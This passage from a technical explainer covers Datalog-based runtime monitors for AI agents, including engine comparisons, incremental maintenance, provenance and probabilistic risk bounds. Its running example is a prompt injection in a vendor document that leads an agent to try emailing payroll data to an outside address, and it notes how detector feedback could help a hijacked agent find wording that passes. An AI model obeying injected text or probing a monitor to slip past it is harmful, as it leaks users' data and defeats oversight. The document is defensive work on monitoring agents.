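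**Classes.** Semmle, a company that GitHub later bought, developed the language behind CodeQL, GitHub's tool for searching source code. Ketsman and Koutris describe it as an object-oriented version of Datalog. A class is a set defined by conditions, much like a derived predicate with one argument. If somebody built a CodeQL database of agent traces, the label for outside emails could look like this:

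```
class ExternalSend extends ToolCall {
  ExternalSend() {
    this.getName() = "send_email" and
    not this.getArg("to").matches("%@company.example")
  }
}
```

The words `extends ToolCall` add the condition that the value is a tool call. Other queries can then use `ExternalSend` as a type.

### Published speed comparisons

The most recent broad comparison comes from Yu and colleagues, who built FlowLog, a compiler for Soufflé-style Datalog programs. They ran 24 benchmarks with 32 threads on a 64-core machine. Some benchmarks applied rules from Doop to Java programs, and the rest used a simplified version of Polonius, which checks memory safety in Rust programs. The timings exclude compilation.

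| Engine compared | FlowLog's median speed advantage, Doop | FlowLog's median speed advantage, Polonius |
|---|---|---|
| Soufflé, compiled | 3.9× | 5.9× |
| DDlog | 22× | 13× |
| Ascent | 14× | 3.3× |

These results are weak evidence about how the engines compare on a small check that runs on one thread. In the scaling test on Polonius, FlowLog ran up to 15 times as fast with 32 threads as with one, while Soufflé barely improved. FlowLog was at most 7 times as fast as Soufflé on any Polonius benchmark, so on a single thread Soufflé would probably have been about twice as fast as FlowLog. FlowLog also used about twice as much memory as Soufflé on the Doop benchmarks.

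*Desyan* (2025) compares Soufflé with Formulog, a language that combines Datalog with functional programming, on one small points-to analysis from Doop. The analysis ran unmodified on Soufflé, but a direct translation into Formulog was more than ten times slower.

### Evaluating only what one question needs

A check on event 8 needs one verdict, but ordinary evaluation derives every tainted event in the database. Magic sets, a technique from the 1980s, rewrite the rules so that the engine derives only facts that could affect the answer. For the question "Is event 8 tainted?", the rewritten rules are:

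```
Need(8).
Need(d)    :- Need(e), DependsOn(e, d).
Tainted(e) :- Need(e), UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- Need(e), DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
```

In the two-agent run, `Need` contains events 8, 7, 6, 3, 2 and 1, so the engine skips the payroll agent's events. In a database of 200 unrelated conversations, it would skip 199 of them. But if every event in a conversation depends on all the earlier ones, checking the latest event requires the whole conversation, and the rewriting doesn't reduce the work of computing `Tainted`.

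It can still save a lot on relations with two arguments, depending on how the recursive rule is written. Consider the last event of a conversation with 1,000 events:

```
Reaches(e, d) :- DependsOn(e, x), Reaches(x, d).   // up to 499,500 facts
Reaches(e, d) :- Reaches(e, x), DependsOn(x, d).   // up to 999 facts
```

Both versions give the same answers. In the first, the engine must find what every earlier event `x` reaches in order to find what `e` reaches. In the second, the engine keeps `e` fixed and extends its list of earlier events one dependency at a time.

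FORGE's published toxic-flow rule suits magic sets because it looks up the message behind the candidate action before it tests for taint. Ketsman and Koutris list Soufflé among the engines that implement magic sets, at least in a restricted form. Soufflé can also turn them off for individual relations with `no_magic`, which makes sense for a relation that the policy needs in full anyway.

### Large batches and small checks

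An engine built for program analysis has to do a different job inside an agent monitor:

| | Program analysis | Inline agent check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A whole program, loaded at the start | A trace that grows between checks |
| Work | One large batch | Many small queries |
| Waiting time | Seconds or minutes may be acceptable | The agent waits before every tool call |
| Rules | Researchers revise them between runs | They may differ by customer or task |
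| Outside calls | Mostly simple functions | Classifiers and language models |
| Parallel work | Many threads on one query | Many queries, each on one thread |

Yu and colleagues call Soufflé's design one-shot, meaning that it loads facts, evaluates the rules once and finishes. Restarting it for each tool call would mean reloading the event graph every time. FORGE avoids this with the pool of workers described earlier, which Palumbo and colleagues derived from Soufflé. These workers run continuously, and a separate service saves the graph to durable storage.

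Each worker has its own copy of the graph, so several can evaluate checks at once without competing for the same tables, but the copies use more memory. With eight workers, the earlier conversation with 250,000 dependency edges takes up two million rows, not counting extra indexes. The workers also repeat evaluations that incremental engines are designed to avoid.

Slow external functions are a greater risk for a worker pool. Suppose the pool has four workers, and one rule calls a language model that takes a second to answer. Four checks of that rule occupy every worker, so a simple check that arrives next waits up to a second. Giving slow checks their own workers or running the model before the query prevents this.

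Palumbo and colleagues released FORGE's code under the name SASY. Its Python client records events and requests verdicts from an engine that runs separately, for instance in a Docker container on the developer's machine. SASY's *Quick Start* shows an option to replace a policy while the engine is running. *Translate a Policy* describes a service that turns written rules into a Soufflé policy and a C++ file for content checks, then validates the result with a compiler. *Enforce Policy on Claude Code* describes a plugin that applies such policies to a coding agent and can ask the user about a call instead of allowing or blocking it.

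### A selection procedure

It saves time to rule out engines on features before measuring their speed.

1. List the features the rules need. FORGE's limit on unscanned edits uses a sum, which bddbddb lacks. According to Ketsman and Koutris, Soufflé supports aggregates but not inside recursion, so it would reject the earlier rule that makes an agent suspect when at least two suspect agents have messaged it. An author can replace so small a count with a join on two different senders.
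2. Check whether the engine can call outside functions, as Soufflé can.
3. Estimate the start-up cost. An earlier paper on FlowLog, *FlowLog* (2025), puts Soufflé's compilation time at about 10 seconds for small programs and 30 for larger ones. Its interpreter avoids this delay but runs about 1.5 times slower. If a compiled check takes 1 millisecond, the interpreter adds half a millisecond, so a 10-second compilation pays off after 20,000 checks. A policy written for a single task will rarely run that often.
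4. Time the rules on the longest expected trace. If evaluating everything again takes too long, test an engine with incremental updates.
5. Decide what explanation the engine has to give for a refusal. Soufflé can produce proof trees, but another engine may leave the team to build its own.
6. Check the licence and maintenance. Soufflé uses the Universal Permissive License. Its newest release on a Soufflé download mirror in August 2025 was 2.5, so a company should be prepared to maintain its own copy.

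Some teams don't need a dedicated Datalog engine. *Compiling Linear Datalog to SQL for Program Analysis* (2026) presents DLSQL, which turns linear Datalog into one standard recursive SQL query. Taint rules are linear, so this suits audits of traces already stored in a SQL database. Datalevin is a database with Datalog queries; Clojurians Log's *releases 2026-01-28* (2026) announced version 0.10.3. For rules without recursion, Open Policy Agent can compile its policy language, Rego, into WebAssembly, a portable format for fast, isolated programs. Cupcake, a guard for coding agents, uses this approach.

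| Candidate | State in 2026 | Best use with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Soufflé | Mature, open source | Inline checks with a stable policy |
| FlowLog | New research compiler, due for demonstration at a conference in October | Long runs that need incremental updates |
| DDlog | Incremental, but used a median of 6.3 times FlowLog's memory in the 2026 tests | Existing systems that already depend on it |
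| DLSQL | New research compiler, published in September | Audits in a SQL database |
| Datalevin | New release in January | Applications that store traces in it |
| Open Policy Agent | Established policy engine without recursive rules | Checks on single calls |
| CodeQL | GitHub's tool for source code | Analysing the code of an agent's tools |
| Doop | A set of analyses, which can run on Soufflé | Examples of efficient recursive rules |
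| bddbddb | Research system from 2004 | Ideas for storing very regular relations |

Soufflé is the sensible starting point for most inline monitors, partly because FORGE shows how to keep it running between checks. FlowLog accepts a similar syntax, so a team can try both without rewriting the whole policy. The trial should replay the same recorded tool calls on both and compare the verdicts as well as how long each engine takes.

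## Updating the answer after each step

Soufflé evaluates a policy from scratch at every check, even if only one event has arrived since the previous check. The alternative is to store the derived facts and change only those that the new event affects. Database researchers call this incremental view maintenance.

The counts below are for the two `Tainted` rules on a run of 1,000 events, assuming that each evaluation examines every dependency edge once. "Full history" is the earlier conversation in which every model response depends on everything before it.

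| Method | Edges examined, each event linked to the previous one | Edges examined, full history |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate again after every event | 499,500 | 83.6 million |
| Update the stored answer | 999 | 250,000 |

Checking only before tool calls would roughly halve the numbers in the first row, but updating the answer would still be better by a factor of more than 100.

### Joining only the new rows

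The idea behind the update also avoids repeated work within a single evaluation. In the payroll run, naive evaluation fired the two `Tainted` rules 27 times to find six tainted events, because every round rederived the old ones. Semi-naive evaluation fires a recursive rule only if at least one of the matched facts was new in the previous round, so it needs six firings. In their 2025 paper on the FlowLog engine, Zhao, Yu and colleagues describe semi-naive evaluation as the standard method in modern engines.

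The same reasoning gives an update rule for a stored join. Let A and B be two relations, and let ΔA and ΔB be the rows that a new event adds to them. Writing ⋈ for a join:

```
(A + ΔA) ⋈ (B + ΔB) = A ⋈ B  +  ΔA ⋈ B  +  A ⋈ ΔB  +  ΔA ⋈ ΔB
```

The engine has already stored A ⋈ B, so it computes only the other three terms. *DBSP* (Budiu, Ryzhyk and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula as part of a general theory of incremental queries.

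When the agent proposes the email at event 8, the recorder adds `Call(8, "send_email")`, `Arg(8, "to", "audit@outside.example")` and `DependsOn(8, 7)`. The stored facts already include `Tainted(7)` and `HasSecret(7)`.

| Join | New rows with old | Old rows with new | New rows with new |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Call` with `Arg` | none | none | `ExternalSend(8)` |
| `DependsOn` with `Tainted` | `Tainted(8)` | none | none |
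| `DependsOn` with `HasSecret` | `HasSecret(8)` | none | none |

The violation rule then derives `Violation(8)` from the three new facts. No event depends on event 8 yet, so the update ends there. An engine that omitted ΔA ⋈ ΔB would never label the email as external and would let it through.

### Why answers disappear

A growing trace is the easy case for rules without negation. Old facts stay true, and a new event depends only on earlier ones, so the engine has to work out facts about the new event and nothing else. Rules that negate only past events, whose verdicts are stable, are just as easy. Several other features of a policy can make the engine withdraw a fact:

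| Feature | What happens | What the engine has to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The agent logs its payroll read at event 9 | `Unlogged(5)` |
| Upper limit | The agent makes an eleventh status check | The answer "between three and ten checks" |
| Time window | The clock passes 11:00 | Permission to pay A-17 on the strength of the 10:00 lookup |
| Revoked role | An administrator removes Dana's right to read vendor files | `May` for Dana, her assistant and the reader |
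| Corrected label | A better classifier clears the vendor document | `Tainted(3)` to `Tainted(8)` |

The log entry and the status check only add rows to the record, but they remove answers, so a query over an append-only log can lose answers as the log grows.

### Counting derivations

Before deleting a fact, the engine has to check whether another derivation still supports it. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) presents an algorithm that stores the number of derivations with each fact. The engine raises the count when it finds a new derivation, lowers it when a derivation no longer holds, and deletes the fact when the count reaches zero.

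Suppose a company wants to know which agents an injected text may have reached:

```
Exposed(x) :- Injected(x).
Exposed(x) :- SentTo(y, x), Exposed(y).
```

Agent A has read the text. It has sent messages to B and C, and both have written to D, so there are two paths from A to D. D and E have written to each other. The company then removes `SentTo(A, B)`, because that message never arrived, and later removes `Injected(A)`, because the text turns out to be harmless.

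| Fact | Count at the start | After removing `SentTo(A, B)` | After also removing `Injected(A)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Exposed(A)` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `Exposed(B)` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `Exposed(C)` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `Exposed(D)` | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| `Exposed(E)` | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The counts give the right answer after the first correction, since D is still exposed through C. After the second, nobody should be exposed, but D and E each keep a count of 1 because they still support each other. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017) therefore restricts the plain counting algorithm to nonrecursive rules.

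### Delete and rederive

Gupta and colleagues' other method, delete-and-rederive, handles recursion by deleting too much and then repairing the damage. For the first correction, it works like this:

1. **Overdelete.** `Exposed(B)` used the removed message, so it goes. `Exposed(D)` has a derivation through B, so it goes too, and `Exposed(E)` follows because it depends on D.
2. **Rederive.** The engine looks for a derivation of each deleted fact from the facts that survive, which are `Exposed(A)` and `Exposed(C)`. It finds one for D, through C, but none for B or E.
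3. **Insert.** The engine restores `Exposed(D)` and applies the rules to it semi-naively, which restores `Exposed(E)`.

Only B loses its label. For the second correction, the engine deletes all remaining labels and finds nothing to restore, so D and E no longer keep each other exposed.

Step 2 can take more work than the original evaluation. Here is one of Hu and colleagues' examples, recast as a rule that finds files attached to the same email:

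```
Together(f, g) :- Attach(m, f), Attach(m, g).
```

Suppose each of 1,000 emails contains the same logo and one file of its own. Evaluating the rule forwards finds 4,000 matches. If someone then removes all the individual files from the record, the engine has to check whether the logo still appears with each of them. With a fixed join order, each of the 1,000 checks goes through all 1,000 emails that contain the logo, a million rows in total. Choosing the join order separately for each check would avoid this, but Hu and colleagues give another example with a sum in the rule where no order helps.

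The remedy combines the two methods. One version counts recursive and nonrecursive derivations separately, which removes the need for these backward searches and limits overdeletion. In the paper's tests, the combined algorithms were usually faster than the originals, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

*Incremental Maintenance of DatalogMTL Materialisations* (2025) extends the delete-and-rederive algorithm to Datalog with time intervals. When 10% of the data was deleted, the extended algorithm was 13.2 times as fast as full evaluation on one dataset and 4.2 times as fast on another. It was slower than full evaluation for large updates to a weather dataset, where the rules weren't recursive and derived few facts. Overdeletion was the slowest step in most cases.

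Overdeletion could be particularly wasteful for agent traces. For example, a 1,000-event conversation might have untrusted inputs at events 3 and 5, with each event depending on the previous one. If a classifier clears event 3, only events 3 and 4 should lose their taint. Delete-and-rederive removes 998 labels and then restores 996 of them, while counting changes only the counters for events 3, 4 and 5. Counting is safe here despite the recursion because dependency edges lead only to earlier events, so no event can support itself. A checker could therefore use plain counting for taint over events and keep delete-and-rederive for relations over agents or bank accounts, which can form cycles.

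### Changes with a sign and a time

Differential dataflow is a programming framework that represents every change as a triple of data, time and difference. A difference of +1 inserts a copy of a row, and −1 removes one. Joins multiply differences, so joining four copies of one row with three copies of a matching row produces twelve copies of the joined row. Adding two more copies of the first row then produces six more.

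Suppose the approval for event 8 reaches the database late, as its ninth update:

```
(Violation(8),        8, +1)
(ApprovalGranted(7),  9, +1)
(Violation(8),        9, −1)
```

The insertion causes a removal, and the system needs no special procedure for it.

Inside a recursive rule, the time also includes the round of evaluation, which solves the problem with D and E. D first becomes exposed in round 3 and E in round 4, so E's message to D can support D only from round 5 onwards. When `Injected(A)` is removed, the resulting removals pass through the same rounds in order and clear every label.

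DDlog translates Datalog directly into differential dataflow. Users supply the rows inserted into or deleted from Datalog relations, and the framework tracks the changes within each round. DBSP treats the database as a sequence of transactions, each with a set of rows with positive or negative weights. Adding up all the changes gives the current database, and subtracting one version from the next gives the change between them. DBSP handles recursion by nesting one sequence inside another.

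DBSP converts weights back into ordinary sets with an operator called `distinct`, which outputs a change only when a row's weight crosses zero. If a fact has three derivations and loses one, `distinct` sends no change to later rules; it sends a −1 only when the fact loses its last derivation.

Budiu and colleagues give the time for a join update as the square of the size of the change. This can't be true of every join, because one new email paired with each of 500 earlier payroll outputs produces 500 rows. They also show that the speed requires more memory, because joins and `distinct` have to store as much data as the relations they work on.

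### FlowLog's results

DDlog's main weakness is how much memory this stored state uses. FlowLog also runs on differential dataflow, but first turns each rule into a tree of operations that it can simplify. It merges neighbouring operations, shares repeated ones between rules and filters out rows that can't match before it joins tables. It chooses a join order by minimising the number of variables any one step handles, because table sizes change too much during recursion to be a reliable guide.

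In 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested FlowLog on 41 combinations of program and dataset. It was the fastest system on 21 of them with 4 threads and on 36 with 64 threads. On four workloads where they tracked memory use, it needed on average 3.5 times less than DDlog but two to three times more than Soufflé. They also tried 91 join orders for three programs. Soufflé timed out on 23 of them. FlowLog finished on all 91, but failed on 25 without its join planning and filtering.

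Each of these tests evaluated a complete dataset once, so they don't measure how quickly FlowLog updates an answer. They may also understate the memory a monitor would need, because one-off runs often replace the numeric difference in each row with a marker that takes no space, while incremental runs need the full number.

In the only update included in the 2026 demonstration, Yu and colleagues removed a single input fact from their Tomcat analysis, which withdrew one derived fact. The update took about 7 milliseconds, compared with 2.23 seconds for a full evaluation. This is close to the best case because so little changed, whereas clearing a document near the start of a long conversation could change nearly every later label.

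### Why FORGE evaluates again

FORGE's event graph only grows during a session, which suits incremental methods. Palumbo and colleagues leave these methods to future work, noting that they add overhead of their own. They suggest that engines such as FlowLog may break even with Soufflé in long sessions.

The measurements support this caution. FORGE's median server time on short customer-service sessions was 0.19 milliseconds, so the 7-millisecond update in the FlowLog demonstration took about 37 times as long as FORGE's whole check. The two figures come from very different programs, but as a rough estimate, if FORGE's time grew in proportion to the number of edges, it would reach 7 milliseconds after about 50 model responses, each followed by a tool output. The break-even point would be later if most of the 0.19 milliseconds is fixed overhead, and earlier if updates to a small event graph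 take less than 7 milliseconds.

Incremental evaluation also reduces delay in a way that total computing time doesn't measure. The engine can update its labels as each event arrives, while the model is still writing its next response, so most of the work is already done when the agent proposes a call.

But facts also have to be removed from FORGE's database, because those about the candidate action and the user's identity apply to only one check. If they stayed, one user's role could authorise another user's call. An incremental engine would have to insert these facts, read the verdict and then remove them. It would be simpler to update `Tainted` and `HasSecret` incrementally and evaluate the final `Allow` and `Deny` rules from scratch for each check.

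### What a checker can forget

Stored answers also let the query engine discard old events. The engine can delete an event if doing so would not change the verdict for any possible continuation of the run.

| Rule | What the checker has to keep |
|---|---|
| No outside email after any payroll read | Whether a payroll read has happened |
| Transfer only to an account looked up in the last hour | The latest lookup time for each account, for an hour |
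| Transfer only to an account looked up at any time | Every account looked up |
| Payments of at most $100 in the whole run | The total |
| Payments of at most $100 in 24 hours | Each payment's time and amount, for 24 hours |
| No outside email influenced by payroll data and untrusted text | Two labels for each event that a later event may depend on |
| Every edit behind a push needs a passing scan | Which edits each scan and later event depends on |

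An "ever before" condition takes little storage if it only checks whether something has happened, but it takes more if it has to match a value. Suppose an agent may pay only accounts it has looked up. With 20 possible accounts, it could have looked up any of over a million sets of accounts. The checker needs a distinct state to represent each set, because any two sets differ in at least one account, which the agent may pay in one case but not the other. If the number of accounts has no limit, neither does the storage required.

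A checker can sometimes evaluate a recursive rule without keeping the whole history. A new event gets its taint from the events it directly depends on, so the checker can delete the edges between older events once it has labelled them. In the full-history conversation, two labels for each of 1,000 events would replace 250,000 edges. If a model drops an old message from its history and nothing else can read that message, the checker can delete the message's labels too.

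With delegation, the checker has to keep even grants that currently have no effect, until they expire or the rules can no longer use them. Suppose the assistant grants the reader a right that the assistant doesn't yet have. If Dana later gives the assistant that right with a high enough limit, the `May` rules should derive permission for the reader as well, but they can't if the checker has discarded the earlier grant.

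Deleting edges also requires the labels to be final. If a classifier clears event 3 the next day, the checker needs the old edges to find which other labels to remove. The checker can drop the edges from memory, but the full log should stay on disk.

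## Explaining why a rule fired

When a checker blocks the email at event 8, three readers may need an explanation. The agent needs to know whether anything would make the email acceptable, so that it can choose its next step. The operator who maintains the policy needs the rule and the facts that matched it, to decide whether the block was a mistake. An auditor needs enough evidence, including the versions of the rules and domain facts, to reach the same verdict months later.

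The agent should usually get the least detail. It may be following an attacker's instructions, and a message with a detector's score and threshold would help it find wording that passes. The full explanation can go to a log that the agent can't read.

### Which facts, and how they combined

Query provenance is a record of which facts and rules produced an answer. If the reply at event 7 came from an outside contractor, it counts as untrusted too, and the email has two tainted sources under the toxic-flow rule without the approval condition.

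| Short name | Fact |
|---|---|
| x | `ExternalSend(8)` |
| s | `SensitiveInput(5)`, the payroll data |
| v | `UntrustedInput(3)`, the vendor document |
| c | `UntrustedInput(7)`, the contractor's reply |
| d4 to d8 | `DependsOn(4, 3)` to `DependsOn(8, 7)` |

**Why-provenance** lists the sets of facts that are each enough to derive the answer. Leaving out sets with superfluous facts, `Violation(8)` has two:

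- {x, s, v, d4, d5, d6, d7, d8}
- {x, s, c, d6, d7, d8}

Both sets contain s, so correcting the payroll label would remove the violation. Clearing the vendor document would not, because the second set doesn't depend on it.

**How-provenance** also shows how the facts combined. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, in *Provenance Semirings* (2007), write it as a polynomial. They multiply facts that a rule joins and add alternative derivations:

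```
Tainted(8)   = v·d4·d5·d6·d7·d8 + c·d8
HasSecret(8) = s·d6·d7·d8

Violation(8) = x · Tainted(8) · HasSecret(8)
             = x·s·v·d4·d5·d6²·d7²·d8² + x·s·c·d6·d7·d8²
```

The square on d8 means that a derivation uses the last link twice, once for the taint and once for the secret.

A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow the usual laws of arithmetic, except that it needs no subtraction or division. Replacing the facts with values from different semirings answers different questions:

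| Values | + | × | Result for `Violation(8)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false, with v false | or | and | True, so the email stays blocked |
| Whole numbers, each fact 1 | plus | times | 2 derivations |
| Costs, each fact 1 | the smaller | plus | 7 through the contractor's reply, which beats 11 through the vendor document |

### Choosing one proof

Recursion can produce infinitely many derivations. Suppose an exposed agent A writes to D, and D and E write to each other. A derivation of D's exposure can start from A's message and then go round the loop between D and E any number of times. If m stands for the facts about A and its message, and p and q for the two messages in the loop, the polynomial for D becomes an endless sum:

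```
Exposed(D) = m + m·p·q + m·p²·q² + …
```

Why-provenance stays finite here, because every later term contains m, which is enough by itself.

Dependencies between events don't form loops, but the number of derivations can still be enormous. If each event depends on all the earlier ones, an untrusted document at event 1 reaches event 32 along 2³⁰ (about a billion) paths.

Engines therefore build one small proof. Zhao, Subotić and Scholz describe Soufflé's method in *Debugging Large-Scale Datalog* (2020). With each derived fact, Soufflé stores the rule that produced it and the height of its lowest proof tree. A base fact has height 0, and a derived fact is one higher than the highest fact in the rule's body. To print a proof, the engine looks for matching body facts with lower heights and repeats this for each of them. The heights fall at every step, so the search can't go round a loop.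 For the email, it gives:

```
Violation(8)                      height 5
  ExternalSend(8)
  Tainted(8)                      height 2
    DependsOn(8, 7)
    Tainted(7)                    height 1
      UntrustedInput(7)
  HasSecret(8)                    height 4
    DependsOn(8, 7)
    HasSecret(7)                  height 3
      DependsOn(7, 6)
      HasSecret(6)                height 2
        DependsOn(6, 5)
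        HasSecret(5)              height 1
          SensitiveInput(5)
```

This proof is correct, but it leaves out the vendor document, which contained the injected instruction. An operator who trusted the contractor might clear event 7 and then find the email still blocked. One more rule lists every untrusted source without listing every path:

```
Source(a, u) :- Violation(a), Reaches(a, u), UntrustedInput(u).
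```

It returns events 3 and 7.

### When the reason is a missing event

With the approval condition restored, the proof tree has a leaf, `not Approved(8)`, that no recorded fact supports. A full justification would show that every way of deriving `Approved(8)` fails. Seven events precede the email, so it would list seven failed matches, or 35,000 if the rule also tried each of 5,000 employees as the approver.

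Why-not provenance explains why an answer is missing from a query's results. It can identify the condition that ruled out each near match, or find facts that would have produced the answer. The second approach suits an agent, but some of its suggestions are dangerous. An approval before the email would prevent the violation, but so would adding the attacker's address to `InternalAddress`. The policy's author should therefore decide which missing facts an agent may try to supply, and name a tool for supplying each one. A useful refusal would include an instruction to call `request_approval` and propose the email again only if the request is approved.

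When FORGE's coding-agent policy blocks a push, the feedback reports that `sast_scan` has not checked the edits and suggests calling that tool. The message for a blocked drug-label query tells the agent to call `register_fda_usage` repeatedly until it gets approval. Palumbo and colleagues included the repetition to test whether agents could follow several steps after a refusal. If a person were answering the requests, the same message would tell the agent to keep asking them until they approved.

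Permission rules make absence harder to explain, because a refusal can mean that no rule matched at all. The bank's Dogwood policy refuses a transfer to B-42 in each of these cases, which follow from the behaviour AWS documents:

| What the history contains | Nearest miss | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No lookup | None | Look up B-42 |
| A lookup that returned A-17 | The account differs | Look up B-42, or correct the transfer |
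| A lookup of B-42 from 65 minutes ago | The time limit | Repeat the lookup |
| A denied lookup of B-42 | The history has an `error` event, not a `response` | The operator must permit the lookup |

The message "No recent lookup" would be accurate in all four cases, but in the last one it would send the agent back to a tool it isn't allowed to use.

### What deployed systems return

Invariant Labs' analyzer returns the matched events and can mark the relevant text inside them. One documented rule forbids `send_email` after a user message that contains "send". In the sample trace, the user asks the agent to send an email to Peter, and the display highlights part of that message and the later call, so an operator can see that the rule blocked what the user wanted. Marking text is riskier for another sample rule, which looks for API keys, because a log that quoted its matches would contain the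 keys.

*VIGIL* gets its explanation from a constraint solver, which tests whether the recorded facts and the policy can all be true together. If they can't, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of these statements that contradict one another on their own. VIGIL finds the offending call in that subset. A core is similar to one set in why-provenance, although solvers don't always return the smallest core.

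When FORGE derives `Deny`, it returns a denial trace or a feedback message. Palumbo and colleagues don't specify what the trace contains, but they print several messages. The toxic-flow message warns the agent that the action would leak sensitive data influenced by untrusted input, and tells it not to email external addresses. The agent tried to send the email only six times across five attack runs, so it seldom retried. The message doesn't identify the injected document or the sensitive file, and an operator would need to know both.

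When a reply breaks FORGE's privacy rule for the four assistants, the private assistant gets feedback to remove all reasons and give only days and times. On the second attempt, the model receives its rejected reply and this feedback, but not the private messages it searched the first time. It therefore can't retrieve more details, but it could repeat those in the rejected reply, so the rule has to check the new reply as well.

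When Dogwood refuses a fourth Slack post in the Strands Box demonstration, the refusal names the rule but doesn't say how long the agent should wait, which depends on the times of the earlier posts. In AgentCore, an `error` event alone doesn't show whether a policy refused the call or the tool failed. AgentCore's trace data for temporal policies shows operators whether temporal evaluation ran, but AWS notes that a temporal policy didn't necessarily match or decide the outcome just because evaluation ran. Agents also need to distinguish refusals from the HTTP 409 error that follows a policy update, because that error requires a new session instead of an approval.

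An auditor needs more data to reproduce a decision in Dogwood than in Cedar. According to InfoQ (2026), Cedar gives the same answer to the same request whatever happened before, so the auditor needs only the request and the policies. Reproducing a temporal decision in Dogwood also requires the session's history. AgentCore deletes that history after 24 hours, so the auditor needs a separate copy.

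### Uncertain facts in the same graph

A label such as `UntrustedInput(7)` may come from a classifier that outputs a probability. FORGE has to turn that probability into a yes or no, which can hide a risk that builds up across several facts. In an example from *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, a policy blocks an outside call if any earlier message contains confidential company information. A classifier gives one message a 0.45 probability of being confidential and another 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, both count as non-confidential and the call goes ahead. The chance that at least one is confidential would be about 0.59 if the two were independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they were not.

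Putting probabilities into the earlier polynomial would give wrong answers, because derivations can share facts. Suppose s has probability 0.5, v has 0.4, c has 0.3, and the other facts are certain. The two derivations of `Violation(8)` then have probabilities 0.20 and 0.15. Treating them as independent gives 1 − 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.32. But both use the same payroll label, s, so if the facts are independent, the correct probability is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.29.

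The derivation graph shows this kind of sharing, but not whether two separate facts tend to be true together. If s, v and c can be correlated in any way, the risk could be as high as 0.50. Similarly, a redaction tool that fails on 10% of files might seem to fail only 1% of the time if an agent runs it twice, but if it misses the same salary figure both times, the risk is still 10%.

### Bounding the risk

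The method in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* computes the highest risk consistent with what the checker knows. In the paper's main example, an agent redacts file `a`, merges the result with file `b`, copies it and sends the copy to an outsider. Each step adds a rule to the derivation graph:

```
Sensitive(i1)  :- Sensitive(a), RedactFail().
Sensitive(i2)  :- Sensitive(i1).
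Sensitive(i2)  :- Sensitive(b).
Sensitive(res) :- Sensitive(i2).
```

File `a` is sensitive with probability 0.9, file `b` with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these facts are independent, the risk is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. In the worst case, redaction fails only when `a` is sensitive and never when `b` is, so the risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks at 30% would let the file through under the first calculation and stop it under the second.

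The graph also shows that confirming `b` was harmless would lower the worst case to 0.1, while clearing `a` would lower it only to 0.2. So a refusal that named `b` would be more useful than one that reported a 30% risk.

A linear program finds the exact worst case by assigning a probability to every combination of true and false facts. It gives zero probability to combinations that break the rules, keeps each input probability within its known bounds, and maximises the probability of a leak. The number of combinations doubles with each added fact, from 64 for six facts to about a trillion for 40.

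The faster version stores only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which takes 861 numbers for 40 facts. The researchers first split long rules so that every derived fact has at most two parents. Each rule then becomes an equation between stored numbers:

```
P(i1) = P(a and redaction fails)
P(i2) = P(i1) + P(b) − P(i1 and b)
```

The table of numbers must also be positive semidefinite, meaning the average of the square of any weighted sum of the facts can't be negative. This makes the problem a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can handle in polynomial time.

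The faster version is sound, meaning that it never permits an action that the exact calculation would block. Every real probability distribution that fits the inputs gives a table that meets these conditions and has the same risk, so the maximum risk over these tables is at least the exact maximum. The faster version may still block too much, because some of the tables come from no real distribution and can raise the maximum.

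The guarantee depends on the input probabilities. The researchers suggest estimating a tool's failure rate from trials and using the upper end of a confidence interval. With their formula, a tool that never failed in 100 trials gets an upper bound of about 3% at 95% confidence. They also assume that attackers can't affect failure rates, which is a large assumption for a detector that reads text an attacker wrote.

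### What the experiments measured

The researchers tested the method on 197 runs of shell commands from Intercode-NL2Bash, 377 agent runs from ATBench and six analyses of cryptographic software. The shell runs contained no data transfers, so the researchers added one at the end of each. Here are the results for the shell runs with a risk limit of 0.2:

| Checker | Blocks that were correct | Violations blocked |
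|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier solver for correlated facts | 97.9% | 100% |
| Separate threshold for each fact | 98.6% | 71.6% |
| Random sampling that assumes independence | 100% | 60.0% |

A "violation" here is a run whose exact worst-case risk exceeds the limit, whether or not anything leaked, so the soundness theorem already implies the semidefinite program's 100% in the last column. The informative result is that the program almost never blocked unnecessarily. When it assumed nothing about correlations, its lowest score for correct blocks on the two agent benchmarks was 98.3%.

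This is still limited evidence about real agents. The researchers generated the probabilities for both agent benchmarks at random, and left out runs with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact calculation would have taken too long.

Assuming independence can also cause too much blocking. In a version of the shell test where all the input files were positively correlated, only 60.6% of the sampling method's blocks were correct at the 0.2 limit. The semidefinite program, which could use the known correlation, reached 98.2%.

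The method averaged 221 milliseconds on the shell runs and 303 on ATBench, compared with 1,015 and 7,227 for Praline. It was slower on the cryptographic analyses, averaging 1,927 milliseconds to Praline's 330. Even its fastest average is over a thousand times FORGE's median server time on customer-service tasks, so a checker might use this method only for actions that depend on uncertain labels.

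The worst-case risk also grows over long runs. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, because the cases in which each file is sensitive might never overlap. If the files were independent, the risk would be 64%. Unless someone supplies information about correlations, the checker will eventually block everything.

### Why the agent acted

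A proof of `Violation(8)` shows why the rule fired, but not why the agent proposed the email. Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE does not need to model why an agent made a choice. The proof would be the same whether the model obeyed the vendor's injected instruction, misread Dana's request or picked the wrong address by accident, so an incident report based only on the proof should not claim that the injection caused the email.

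The text of the events can provide better evidence. If the outside address appears nowhere in the run except in the injected instruction, the model probably took it from there. The agent's own account is weaker evidence, since the model that writes it has also read the injected text.

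## Testing whether the rules stop violations

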